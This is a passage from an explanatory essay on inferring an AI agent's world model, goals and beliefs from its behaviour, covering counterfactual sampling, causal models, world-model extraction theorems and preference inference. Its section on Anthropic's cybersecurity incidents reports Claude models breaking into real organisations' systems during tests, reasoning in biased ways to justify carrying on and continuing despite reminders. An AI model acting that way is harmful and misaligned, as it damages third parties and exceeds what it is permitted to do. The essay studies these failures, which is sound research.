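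It may also be unclear whether the seed would have been the same. If a system takes its seed from the clock, a longer prompt might have arrived a moment later and received a different seed. We can stipulate that the seed stays the same, but that is part of the question we are asking, not something we learn from the code.

Real samplers often have extra rules too, such as considering only the few most probable words, and Chatzi and colleagues note that such rules can break stability. Suppose a sampler that considers only the top two words originally drew word 2. If the probabilities of words 1, 2 and 3 then change from 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.35, 0.3 and 0.35, word 2 falls to third and can no longer be drawn. Word 1 may replace it, even though word 1 has become less probable and word 2's probability hasn't changed.

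The code and the seed therefore determine what the whole system would have produced, once we have specified what stays the same. But we learn little about the network from this, because reordering the vocabulary in an interval sampler could change the counterfactual answers without changing any probability the network computes. An explanation of the network should account for those probabilities.

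### Moving all the chance to the beginning

We can describe a process that involves chance at every step with an equivalent deterministic model, in which chance only selects the starting state. Armstrong (2018), in *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments*, proves this for partially observed decision processes that run for any finite number of turns. In these processes, an agent repeatedly acts and receives an observation that may reveal only part of the environment's state.

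To construct the new environment, we imagine sampling a complete list before the first turn. The list gives the next state for every turn, state and action, as well as every observation. We make this list part of the hidden starting state, so everything that follows is deterministic. The new environment also gives the same counterfactuals as the original, in the sense that several agents who shared one list could not tell the two environments apart by comparing what happened to them.

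Two deterministic models can fit everything an agent observes and still give different counterfactuals. Suppose an agent acts once, choosing between two actions that each have two equally likely results. In one environment, a separate coin flip determines the result of each action, while in another, a single flip determines both. The agent can't distinguish these environments because it sees the result of only one action. We can write either environment as a deterministic model, with four equally likely starting states for the first and two for the second. The models give different answers about what the other action would have led to, so requiring determinism doesn't help us choose between them.

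Armstrong's definition assumes separate draws for different actions in the same state. If we treat the two prompts in the three-word case as different actions, the counterfactual probabilities are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, because drawing word 1 at one prompt gives no information about what the sampler would have drawn at the other.

### Causal models that leave the outcome open

Beckers (2025), in *Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that we shouldn't have to invent such lists. Suppose a patient received no treatment and did not recover. A standard causal model must include hidden variables that determine whether she would have recovered with treatment. Beckers thinks it is often more realistic to say that with treatment she might or might not have recovered. In a nondeterministic model, an equation can therefore give a set of possible values instead of a single one.

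Beckers argues that even if every event has a complete cause, we may not be able to sort those causes into separate variables with stable rules. Beckers quotes the statisticians Dawid and Senn, who object that treating a patient's unobserved response as a real quantity makes sense only in a fully deterministic universe, and that even then we rarely have the information to use it.

Nondeterministic models also require a choice about which actual outcomes to keep when we ask what would have happened otherwise. Suppose Alice tossed a coin and got heads, and we ask what would have happened if somebody had made her toss it. Beckers keeps the actual outcome wherever its causes have the same values as before, so the coin still lands heads. Barbero (2026), in *Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic causal laws*, allows either heads or tails, because the intervention has replaced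 Alice's own reasons for tossing.

For the three-word case, Beckers's approach allows any of the words at the other prompt, which is sensible if we know only the network's probabilities. But a chatbot's random numbers are the kind of separate hidden variable that Beckers doubts we can always find. If the system has saved them, a model that leaves the choice of word open omits something we could know.

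### Determinism as a demand on explanations

Because the network itself is deterministic, we have another way to test explanations of it. Suppose we explain a network's choice between "is" and "are" by two variables, whether the subject is singular and whether the nearest noun is singular. We then collect 1,000 sentences with a singular subject and a plural nearest noun. The network gives "is" the higher probability in 700 of them and "are" in the other 300. Both variables have the same values in every sentence, so they can't account for the split. The explanation is missing at least one other variable, such as the distance between the subject and the verb.

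We need to apply this test to the probabilities, not the sampled words. If the network gave "is" a probability of 0.7 in each of these sentences, the sampled words would also split about 70 to 30, but the sampler would cause that split.

An explanation that fails the test may still be good enough for some purposes. Barbero compares such cases to a law that predicts only the range within which a cannonball will land, because it leaves out the wind. Someone who only needs to know how often a network makes a mistake may be satisfied with "30% of the time". But that figure doesn't explain why the network gets one sentence right and another wrong.

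It is easy to add variables until they fix every outcome, but this doesn't narrow the explanations to one. We could add a variable that is true for exactly the 300 sentences in which the network prefers "are". This removes the split without explaining anything, much as Armstrong's list puts every result into the starting state. We can exclude such a variable by requiring it to work on new sentences, for which a list of old ones gives no prediction.

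More plausible variables can also coincide, as redness and flicker did for the delivery robot. In each of the 300 sentences, the verb might be more than five words from the subject and separated from it by a comma, while neither is true of the other 700. An explanation based on distance and one based on commas would then both account for every sentence.

Testing every possible input would remove ties of this kind, but not all ties. Tens of thousands of explanations were consistent with the small XOR network's output on all four inputs. Any set of intermediate variables passes such a test if it keeps enough information to determine the output, whether or not the network computes those variables.

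## A medical agent whose behaviour fits two models of the world

We often predict what people and animals will do from what they seem to believe. A bear hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce, and this helps us guess how bears will act as winters get warmer. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) use this example to ask how far we can infer the world model an AI system acts on from its behaviour in one environment, and so predict what it would do in another.

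Here "world model" still means an agent's causal model of its surroundings. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people also use the term for learned simulators and for models that generate video.

### Two models that predict the same results

In Bellot and colleagues' main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B, and tries to get as many patients as possible to recover. Recovery also depends on blood pressure, which is either healthy or unhealthy, and on hidden factors such as fitness. There are five equally common types of patient, and the agent can't tell which type a patient is:

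| Type of patient | Blood pressure | With treatment A | With treatment B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | healthy | stays ill | recovers |
| 2 | unhealthy | stays ill | recovers |
| 3 | unhealthy | recovers | stays ill |
| 4 | healthy | recovers | recovers |
| 5 | unhealthy | stays ill | stays ill |

Treatment A cures 40% of patients and treatment B cures 60%, so the agent prescribes B. Bellot and colleagues assume that the agent is "grounded", meaning that it correctly predicts how often each combination of blood pressure and recovery follows each treatment.

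Now suppose the patients also take a blood-pressure drug, which makes everyone's blood pressure healthy. The agent knows about the drug but has never seen its results. Two causal models that both imply the table above make different predictions about these patients:

| Type of patient | Model 1, treatment A | Model 1, treatment B | Model 2, treatment A | Model 2, treatment B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
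| 1 | stays ill | recovers | stays ill | recovers |
| 2 | stays ill | stays ill | recovers | stays ill |
| 3 | stays ill | recovers | recovers | stays ill |
| 4 | recovers | recovers | recovers | recovers |
| 5 | stays ill | recovers | recovers | stays ill |
| Expected benefit | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Under Model 1, the agent should keep prescribing B. Under Model 2, it should switch to A.

Patients of types 1 and 4 already had healthy blood pressure, so the drug changes nothing for them and the models must agree. The models can disagree about types 2, 3 and 5 because nobody has seen these patients with healthy blood pressure.

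The two models are competing accounts of what the agent believes. An agent acting on either one would prescribe B to every patient until the blood-pressure drug arrived, much as the delivery robot would stop at the crossing under either of its world models.

### When we can rule out a treatment

We can still infer something about what the agent will do from its behaviour. We can find the lowest and highest benefit that any grounded agent could expect from each treatment once the drug has fixed everyone's blood pressure.

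For a given treatment, let h be the share of patients whose blood pressure was healthy without the drug, and let r be the recovery rate among them. These patients would respond as before, so they contribute rh to the expected benefit. The agent might believe that none of the others would recover, or that all of them would. The benefit it expects is therefore at least rh and at most rh + 1 − h. In the example, h is 0.4 for both treatments, while r is 0.5 for A and 1 for B:

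| Treatment | Lowest expected benefit | Highest expected benefit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.4 | 1 |

We can rule out a treatment if its highest possible benefit is below another treatment's lowest possible benefit. B's lowest minus A's highest is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and A's lowest minus B's highest is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. Both differences are negative, so we can't rule out either treatment.

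Model 2 reaches the bound of −0.4. Under Model 1, A is worse than B by only 0.6, but changing the model so that type 2 also recovers with B increases the difference to 0.8. Without data, either difference could have been as low as −1.

The full criterion also allows for information that the agent has about a patient, such as whether the patient has headaches. If m is the share of patients who have both headaches and healthy blood pressure without the drug, and r is now the recovery rate among these patients, the two limits become

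lowest = rm / (m + 1 − h) and highest = (rm + 1 − h) / (m + 1 − h).

The denominator includes all patients with unhealthy blood pressure because any of them might have headaches once the drug has changed their blood pressure. Without such information, m equals h and the denominators are 1.

Bellot and colleagues prove that this criterion is exact. Whenever it fails to rule out any treatment, we can construct two models that fit all the data but rank the treatments in opposite orders, so a better analysis of the same data wouldn't help.

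The criterion can succeed only if the intervention sets the variable to a value that was already common. If h is the same for both treatments, h must be above one half. With h at 0.4, the agent would have been unpredictable whatever results the treatments had. If instead 80% of patients had healthy blood pressure, and B cured 90% of them while A cured 10%, B's lowest benefit would be 0.72 and A's highest would be 0.28, so we could be sure that the agent would not prescribe A.

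Relaxing the assumptions widens the bounds. If the agent's predictions can be slightly wrong, the bounds in the example fall to about −0.55 and −0.88. If the agent knows only that something has changed how blood pressure arises, but not what, its past behaviour puts no limits on its preferences. The same is true if it pursues an unknown goal that may be unrelated to recovery. But the bounds can narrow if the agent has also learned the results of other experiments, such as ones that fix some of the variables the new intervention will fix.

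### The Causal Hierarchy Theorem

The medical agent intervened on treatment by choosing it, but nobody has intervened on blood pressure. Among patients who receive treatment A, for example, we only observe that half of those with healthy blood pressure recover, compared with a third of the others.

The Causal Hierarchy Theorem, which Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues proved in 2020, implies that such observations are normally not enough. Almost every causal model has an alternative that predicts the same observations but different effects of interventions, and another that predicts the same effects of interventions but different counterfactuals.

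The first table doesn't determine how types 2, 3 and 5 would respond to either treatment if their blood pressure were healthy. Each of these six unknown results has two possibilities, so there are 64 ways to fill them in. B is better in 42 of these, A is better in 7, and the treatments tie in 15. The agent may treat some of the 64 as much more plausible than others, so these counts don't make it six times as likely to choose B as A.

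An extra assumption can close the gap. Suppose the agent assumes that no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and recovery. It would then expect everyone on the drug to respond like the patients who already had healthy blood pressure, with A curing half of them and B curing all of them, so it would prescribe B. This assumption is false in both models, because a patient's hidden type affects both variables. Bellot and colleagues show that a weaker assumption, which allows for a third variable that researchers can measure, still narrows the bounds. To use such an assumption, we need to know that the agent makes it, whether or not it is true.

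Counterfactual beliefs are even harder to infer. Suppose 30% of the patients in one group recover with some treatment. Bellot and colleagues prove that a grounded agent could believe that anywhere from none to all of these patients would have recovered if they had belonged to a different group. Its behaviour therefore can't show whether it intends to be fair in the sense that patients would do equally well if their group were different.

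### Agents that adapt to many changes

Other theorems seem to give the opposite result. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove that if an agent adapts well to enough changes in its environment, its choices determine an approximate causal model of that environment. They assume that:

- We know the agent's utility function, which assigns a value to each decision in each situation.
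- The agent has low regret after every change, meaning that its expected utility is close to the best possible.
- The changes include many interventions on every relevant variable, as well as random mixtures of them, and the agent knows which change has occurred.
- The best decision depends on the state of the environment, but the decision doesn't affect the variables in the environment that determine its utility.

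The model is extracted by finding the point at which the agent switches from one decision to another. Suppose a different hospital agent decides whether patients stay overnight. Staying is worth 0.8 whatever happens. Going home is worth 1 if the patient remains well and 0 if the patient relapses, and the decision doesn't affect whether the patient relapses. We want to know p, the probability of a relapse when a drug makes the patient's blood pressure healthy.

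We tell the agent that the patient will get this drug with probability q, and will otherwise get something that always prevents a relapse. Sending the patient home is then worth 1 − qp. When q is 0, the agent sends the patient home. As we gradually raise q, the agent starts keeping the patient when q passes 0.4. At q = 0.4 the two options are equally good, so 1 − 0.4p = 0.8 and p must be 0.5.

We can then repeat the procedure with a drug that makes blood pressure unhealthy. If p changes, blood pressure affects relapse. Richens and Everitt work backwards in this way from the variables that affect utility directly to those that affect it through other variables, until they have all the causal links and their probabilities.

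An agent with some regret may switch a little too early or too late. When the regret is small, the errors in the extracted model grow in proportion to it, and we may miss weak causal links. The method also fails in a few finely balanced environments, such as one where a variable changes how much the utility varies but not its average, so even a perfect agent has no reason to respond to it.

Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to make low-regret decisions after these changes. This makes the theorem less surprising, because the model and the ability to adapt contain the same information.

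### Agents that reach many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment the same and varies the goal instead. The agent moves between a finite number of states, each reachable from every other. Its goals are sequences of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. The paper assumes that the agent sees the current state and that, for every goal with up to n sub-goals, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible, where δ is its failure rate.

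The agent's choices then determine the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If the agent always performs as well as possible and P is 0.5, the error is at most 0.1 with 51 sub-goals and at most 0.05 with 201. Halving this bound takes about four times as many sub-goals, but not necessarily four times as much time, because a single sub-goal can take many steps.

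The method gives the agent a choice between two bets. Suppose that a robot is pushing a stiff door, and that each push opens it with probability 0.35. We ask the robot to do one of two things:

- turn left, then push the door 20 times and have it open at most k times;
- turn right, then push the door 20 times and have it open more than k times.

The robot can't influence how often the door opens, so a perfect agent turns towards the more likely bet. "More than k" is more likely when k is 6 or less, and "at most k" when k is 7 or more. So the robot switches between 6 and 7, which suggests a probability of 0.30 to 0.35.

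An imperfect robot may choose wrongly when the bets are almost equally likely, which happens when k is close to the expected number of openings. The range of such values grows roughly with the square root of the number of pushes, so its size relative to the number of pushes shrinks roughly as one over that square root.

The theorem doesn't apply to agents that care only about the next state. We may learn from their choices which of two actions is more likely to lead to a given state, but Richens and colleagues prove that we can't use those choices to put any limits on how likely either action is to lead there.

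They also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions, but the average error still fell at about the expected rate as the agents learned to reach longer goals.

### Why the theorems agree

Bellot and colleagues want to predict the medical agent's choice after an intervention for which they haven't observed its behaviour. Richens and Everitt start with its choices after every intervention, including this one. Seeing the agent prescribe A to a patient on the blood-pressure drug would rule out Model 1, and seeing it prescribe B would rule out Model 2. The extraction method is therefore consistent with the Causal Hierarchy Theorem, because it uses choices made under interventions to answer questions about interventions.

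Richens and Everitt also assume that the agent adapts well. Agents acting on Model 1 and Model 2 do equally well without the blood-pressure drug, but they can't both choose the better treatment once patients take it. If nothing in an agent's training distinguishes the models, we have no guarantee that it will adapt. Richens and Everitt point out that no training method can guarantee good decisions after all these changes unless the training data and the method's assumptions together determine the causal relations.

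Their proof doesn't strictly cover the medical agent, because a treatment affects whether the patient recovers. They expect the result to extend to such cases, because the assumption that excludes those cases is there mainly to simplify the proof.

The theorem about goals is consistent with the medical example for a different reason. In a version of the example with many steps, the extraction would show how often each combination of blood pressure and recovery follows each treatment, and these frequencies are the same in Models 1 and 2. An agent acting on either model could therefore be perfect at reaching any sequence of goals in its usual environment. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one.

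### Random choices and hidden states

The theorem about goals assumes, among other things, that the agent never chooses at random and that it sees the full state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions.

If the agent randomises, we look at which bet it chooses more often. The failure rate now has to be below one half, because an agent that always tossed a coin between the two bets would have at least half the best possible chance of success, but its choices would be the same for every k and we could learn nothing from them. With the stiff door and a failure rate of 20%, the estimate could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.35. The error still shrinks as one over the square root of the number of pushes, but the guarantee is weaker than for agents that don't randomise.

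The result for hidden states is stranger because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Such an agent can show that it knows its environment only by its first choice, when it has to decide which bet is more likely to succeed. After that, it can wander at random and will eventually reach the door and push it as many times as the goal requires, though it may never find out that it has succeeded.

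Cifuentes points out that this result depends on defining the goals in terms of the real states. If the goals concerned only what the agent observes, and every state looked the same, the agent could perform perfectly without knowing anything about the environment. A penalty for taking a long time might also invalidate the result, since wandering at random would no longer be the best policy. The theorem therefore shows less about agents with poor senses than it first seems to.

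### False models that excuse poor performance

The theorems also require the agent to be competent at a very wide range of goals. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, argue that this is unrealistic. They prove that if an agent makes any mistakes and decides only from its current state and goal, its failure rate gets arbitrarily close to 100% on some long enough goals.

They propose testing one transition (a state, an action and a possible next state) at a time, using goals whose best possible chance of success depends only on that transition. If the agent does well on these goals, the error in the extracted probability is at most about 1/n plus a term that grows with the failure rate. However, they need to know the real probability, or have a good estimate of it, to decide which transitions pass, so the method checks an agent's knowledge against what researchers already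 know.

An agent in a maze with 625 cells had one task that relied on transitions that had passed and another that relied on transitions that had failed. It reliably fetched a key and opened a door in the first task, but it often got stuck in loops in the second, which involved a pen and paper.

Lu and colleagues also prove that behaviour alone need not determine every transition. If an agent does badly at a set of goals, we can construct a false model under which the same behaviour counts as good. Suppose a robot always goes to the door on the left, which opens 30% of the time, instead of the one on the right, which opens 60% of the time. Its route fits both an agent that has accurate probabilities but plans badly and one that plans well with a false model in which the left-hand door opens 70% of the time.

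We can choose between these explanations by assuming something about how well the robot plans. Richens and colleagues show that if an agent acts nearly optimally according to its own model, their method recovers that model, whether or not the model is accurate. But this assumes that the agent has a model and acts consistently on it, which is part of what we might want to find out.

### Whether the model is inside the agent

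None of these theorems shows whether an agent stores a world model, or how. Bellot and colleagues use causal models to describe the agent's decisions mathematically and make no claim about what happens inside it. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct a model, but not that the agent uses one to plan.

Suppose a programmer worked out the best decision for every question we could ask the overnight hospital agent and stored the answers in a list. An agent that looked up its decisions in this list would switch at the same value of q, so we would again calculate that p is 0.5. But no entry in the list stands for p, and the agent never calculates it. The programmer needed to know p to write the list, but the agent need not store that information as a model.

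This resembles the problem of flexible maps between networks and algorithms, where the map could perform the computation that researchers attributed to the network. The extraction method is less open to that objection because it is the same for every agent and environment that meets the assumptions. It therefore can't supply facts about a particular environment, whereas a map trained on one network might. But it does carry out a calculation that the agent may never perform.

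Researchers have to look inside an agent to find out whether it has an internal model and uses it. Richens and Everitt cite a network that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Other researchers found a representation of the board in its activations, and when they changed this representation, the predicted moves changed to match. With such methods, they can also find knowledge that doesn't show up in behaviour. Richens and colleagues note that an agent may know a great deal about its environment but plan too badly for anyone to recover that knowledge from its choices.

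## Telling an agent's goals from its errors

With the medical agent, we knew the agent's goal and had to infer its beliefs. The theorems about extracting world models also mostly assume a known goal. Often, though, we know neither the agent's goal nor its beliefs. If it does something strange, it may have a strange goal, or it may be pursuing an ordinary goal badly.

### A maze with two cues

An experiment can sometimes settle what an agent responds to. In an early demonstration, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2020) trained two agents to walk through a T-shaped maze in a simple computer game (*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*). A reward pill lay at the left or right end, and the floor was either grass or sand. Agent A trained only in mazes where the type of floor always predicted the pill's side. Agent B trained on all four combinations of floor and pill side.

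In mazes like agent A's, both agents nearly always reached the pill. Watching them could not show whether they followed the pill or the floor, so the researchers varied the two separately and estimated the results from 1,000 runs:

| Test | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Change nothing: how often the agent reaches the pill | 99% to 100% | about 100% |
| Place the pill at random: how often the agent reaches it | 47% to 54% | about 100% |
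| Choose the floor at random: how often the agent goes to that floor's usual side | 99% to 100% | 50% to 52% |

Agent A follows the floor and agent B follows the pill, but the experiment doesn't show whether agent A has an odd goal or makes a mistake. It may want to go left on one floor and right on the other, or it may want the pill and act as if the floor shows where the pill is.

### Three accounts of an agent that always picks tea

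Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that we can never separate an agent's goals from its mistakes using its behaviour alone. They split an agent into a reward function, which gives a value to each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns those values into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill, bias and error.

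Suppose an agent always picks tea over coffee. At least three accounts fit:

| Account | Value of tea | Value of coffee | How the agent chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | It picks the drink with the higher value |
| Perverse | −1 | 0 | It picks the drink with the lower value |
| Habit | 0 | 0 | It picks tea whatever the values are |

More experiments can't tell us which of the three accounts is right. Suppose we offer the agent £5 to take coffee, and it does. On the rational account, the money is worth 2, so the agent prefers coffee with the money, worth 2 in total, to tea, worth 1. On the perverse account, the money is worth −2, and the agent again picks the option with the lower total. On the habit account, the agent also has a habit of taking coffee when offered £5. All three accounts would still fit even if we knew what the agent would do in every possible situation, as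 Armstrong and Mindermann assume we do.

The rational and perverse accounts predict the same behaviour, so if we only want to predict the agent, they are two ways of stating the same theory. The difference between them matters when somebody wants to help it. A robot that orders drinks for the agent should order tea if the rational account is right and coffee if the perverse one is. If the habit account is right, either drink will do.

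If the robot knows only that values lie between −1 and 1, it can't protect itself well against ordering the wrong drink. If it orders tea when coffee is worth 1 and tea −1, it loses 2, the most it could lose. Tossing a coin reduces the expected loss to 1. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that no strategy can guarantee a loss of less than half the maximum.

### Why simplicity does not pick out the intended account

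Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given account. They argue that this measure doesn't favour the account we would consider reasonable.

Suppose the shortest program for everything a person would do has a million symbols. Any account of the person has to reproduce this behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than that. The habit account is the same program plus perhaps 50 symbols that set all values to zero, so it is always close to the simplest account.

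A reasonable account also has to specify which choices are mistakes. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann discuss, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full list of what people pay includes this effect, but it doesn't show how much of each payment is due to bias. Armstrong and Mindermann think a reasonable account needs a lot of such information, which would make it longer than the habit account.

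They offer this last step only as a conjecture, and it is the weakest part of the argument. Human behaviour is very complicated. If people's desires and ways of planning really produce it, a description of both may be the shortest program for the behaviour. The reasonable account would then be shorter than the habit account, but only by the roughly 50 symbols that the habit account adds.

The perverse account is harder to dismiss. We can turn any account into its opposite with very few symbols, by reversing the sign of every value and having the planner reverse it back. Which version is shorter can depend on the programming language. If a language has a built-in command for finding the lowest number but not the highest, the perverse account of the tea drinker may be shorter.

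Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem either. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complicated would exclude all three simple accounts but allow others, such as one in which the agent acts from habit in half of all situations and rationally in the rest.

### Assumptions that narrow the choice

We can infer values if we assume something about how the agent chooses. Inverse reinforcement learning, the attempt to work out a reward function from behaviour, often assumes that the agent is noisily rational, so that it usually picks the better option and makes random errors. If T and C are the values of tea and coffee, the probability of picking tea is

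e^T / (e^T + e^C).

If the agent picks tea 73% of the time, T − C is about 1. The values could be 1 and 0, or 5 and 4, but this ambiguity is harmless because it doesn't affect which drink is better or by how much. If an agent always picks tea, its choices give only a lower limit on T − C. A difference of 6 would produce 100 teas in a row about 78% of the time, and any larger difference would do so more often.

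The assumption can also mislead us. Suppose a customer prefers tea but takes the first item on the menu 80% of the time, and the café always lists coffee first. The formula implies that coffee is better by about 1.4, and more visits only make us more confident of this. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the standard models of choice are wrong in most applications. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out, for the most common models, exactly how ambiguous the reward function remains and how far an agent can depart from the model before the inference fails. Even with these results, we still need a model to start from.

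In the café, we could reverse the menu and find that position matters, just as the maze experiment separated the pill from the floor. We would still have to decide whether taking the first item is a bias or a preference for first items. Armstrong and Mindermann call such decisions normative assumptions. People often agree about each other's desires and mistakes, so they must share assumptions of this kind.

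*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) considers how many assumptions a computer would need to tell people's preferences from their biases. In the optimistic case, people label a few examples of each, and the computer can then make sense of psychology papers and novels, which contain much more information about both. In the pessimistic case, biases and preferences are too entangled for a few examples to separate them, and the computer might treat the writing of a psychology paper as just more behaviour to predict.

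In a comment on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. If someone takes the first item on the menu but approves of ordering tea, the difference may reveal a bias. This seems a promising way to make fewer assumptions, although it still assumes that approval is the better guide to what people want.

### Evidence from training and from inside the agent

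One objection is that we know more about a trained agent than how it behaves. In another of Déletang and colleagues' experiments, an unknown agent took a red pill after the right-hand gate had opened, and they asked what it would have taken if the left-hand gate had opened instead. They knew it came from a population in which training had rewarded some agents for red pills and the rest for green ones. From this they calculated a 99% probability that it would still have taken red. They say we can't expect to answer such questions without knowledge of similar agents.

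An agent does not always pursue what its training rewarded. Training rewarded agent A only for reaching pills, but the agent learned to follow the floor. Its training history is still useful because it shows that the agent never saw the two cues separated. We therefore know to test the agent with the cues separated, but we cannot predict the result from the history.

The agent's internal workings may also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has strong cards, but Bob is playing as if his are stronger. Alice calls his bet. She may want to win money and expect to win because of her cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and expect to lose because he seems confident. If we could read the program she follows, and saw that it calculates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when this is above one half, we would conclude that she wants the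 money.

This conclusion depends on knowing that a variable in the program stands for the chance of winning. Programmers' labels can tell us that, but the activations in a network have no labels. Suppose researchers find an activation that rises when tea is available, and increasing it makes an agent more likely to choose tea. They could call it a desire that the agent acts on, or a dislike that the agent perversely acts against. Internal evidence can count against the habit account by showing that an agent compares two numbers instead of looking up its choice in a list. To choose between the rational and perverse accounts, we still need an assumption about what makes something a desire.

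### Whether Claude had a false belief or was reckless

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that several of the company's Claude models had entered real organisations' computer systems during security tests. The instructions described a fictional exercise without internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the models online. Anthropic attributed the three incidents mainly to operational failures and thought Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the exercise.

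In September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic withdrew this diagnosis, which had relied too much on what the models wrote in their reasoning. Anthropic now described two problems: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

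The strongest evidence of bias came from Claude Mythos 5. During the incident, only 1% of its actions were followed by reasoning that clearly treated new evidence as a sign of the real internet. When researchers showed the same pieces of evidence one at a time to other copies of the model, those copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but it interpreted it differently during the task.

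To separate belief from recklessness, Anthropic edited the records of the incidents and re-ran the models from chosen points. If a false belief caused the behaviour, correcting the belief should stop it. If the model was indifferent to harm, it should carry on. The models choose their words partly at random, so the researchers compared rates over many runs:

| Model | Edit to the record | Result |
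|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Hints that the systems were real | It carried on about as often as before |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the system was on the public internet | It never took the original harmful step, but in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so |
| Internal research model | An invented company name in place of the real one | It backed off in 0% of runs, down from 5.5% |
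| Internal research model | A statement in its own reasoning that the situation was real | It backed off in 100% of runs |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the target was an established business | It acted against the target in 67% of runs, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | It acted against the target in 23% of runs |
| Opus 4.7 | An explicit prohibition in the instructions | It acted against the target in 0% of runs |

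The causes seem to differ between models. Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was real but assumed it had permission, so a false belief about permission explains much of what it did. It was also careless and almost never checked. The internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and came to the wrong conclusion. When researchers replayed this stage, it reached the same conclusion 75% of the time. A false belief explains more of this model's behaviour than it does of Mythos 5's, although bias helped produce the belief.

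Mythos 5 is the hardest case. At one point, hints that the systems were real led it to write that they might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it acted just as often. This looks like recklessness, but the model was not completely indifferent, because a plain statement that the systems were real did stop the original step.

A simple calculation shows why a mistaken belief is hard to tell from recklessness here. Suppose an agent carries on whenever p × H is less than 1, where p is the probability it gives to the systems being real, and H is the weight it gives to avoiding harm relative to making progress on the task. An agent with p = 0.05 and H = 10 carries on, and so does one with p = 0.5 and H = 1.5. Both would stop if they were certain that the systems were real. The first agent has a badly mistaken belief but gives harm a lot of weight, while the second is unsure whether the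 systems are real and gives harm less weight.

Hints that the environment is real could distinguish these agents, because the one that cares more would stop if the hints raised p to 0.5. Mythos 5 didn't stop, which favours recklessness if its written doubts reflected what it believed. But the hints may have changed what it wrote more than what it believed. Anthropic also used tools that translate activations into words, and their output sometimes described the environment as real while the model wrote that it was simulated. Anthropic considers this weak evidence because the tools can produce false descriptions.

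Another result fits neither explanation well. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of runs when the last thing it had read was a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task, but in only 40% when three of its own turns followed the reminder. The model seems to have continued partly because it was already doing so, which is closer to the habit account.

Anthropic looked for a single cause in training but did not find one. Many training tasks take place in simulations, which may have made the models too ready to conclude that they are in one. A version of Mythos 5 given more training in respecting limits averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released version. This suggests that training affects the problem, but the extra training could have improved the model's judgement of evidence, made it more cautious, or both.

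In new simulations of the incidents, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, and a newer model, Mythos 5.1, did so in 33%. The simulations are flawed because in all these runs the models' reasoning treated at least part of the situation as fake, which this time was correct. Anthropic concluded that the original incidents were serious but not a new kind of misalignment, and it found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task. It also arranged for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate independently.

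### Whether there is always a fact to find

Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief, and philosophers have argued for much longer about whether such questions always have an answer.

In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", but it might also mean "undetached part of a rabbit", because the two are always present together. The linguist could point twice and ask whether this is the same gavagai. But the word translated as "same" might mean "part of the same animal as", so the answers would fit either translation. Quine concluded that two complete translations could fit everything the speakers would ever say and still conflict, with no fact that makes one of them correct. This goes beyond underdetermination,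 in which one rival may be true although we can't tell which from the evidence.

Donald Davidson applied a similar argument to beliefs. In his 1974 example, a ketch sails past and your friend admires the "yawl". (Both boats have two masts, but the smaller one stands in a different place.) Your friend may have misjudged the mast's position, or may have seen it correctly but use "yawl" differently from you. We can't work out what people mean without assuming something about what they believe, and vice versa. Davidson's solution was a principle of charity, under which we interpret people as mostly consistent and mostly right. Charity would exclude the perverse account of the tea drinker, and it is the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say we need. Davidson accepted that some indeterminacy would remain, but he compared it to the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit,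 which give different numbers for the same temperature.

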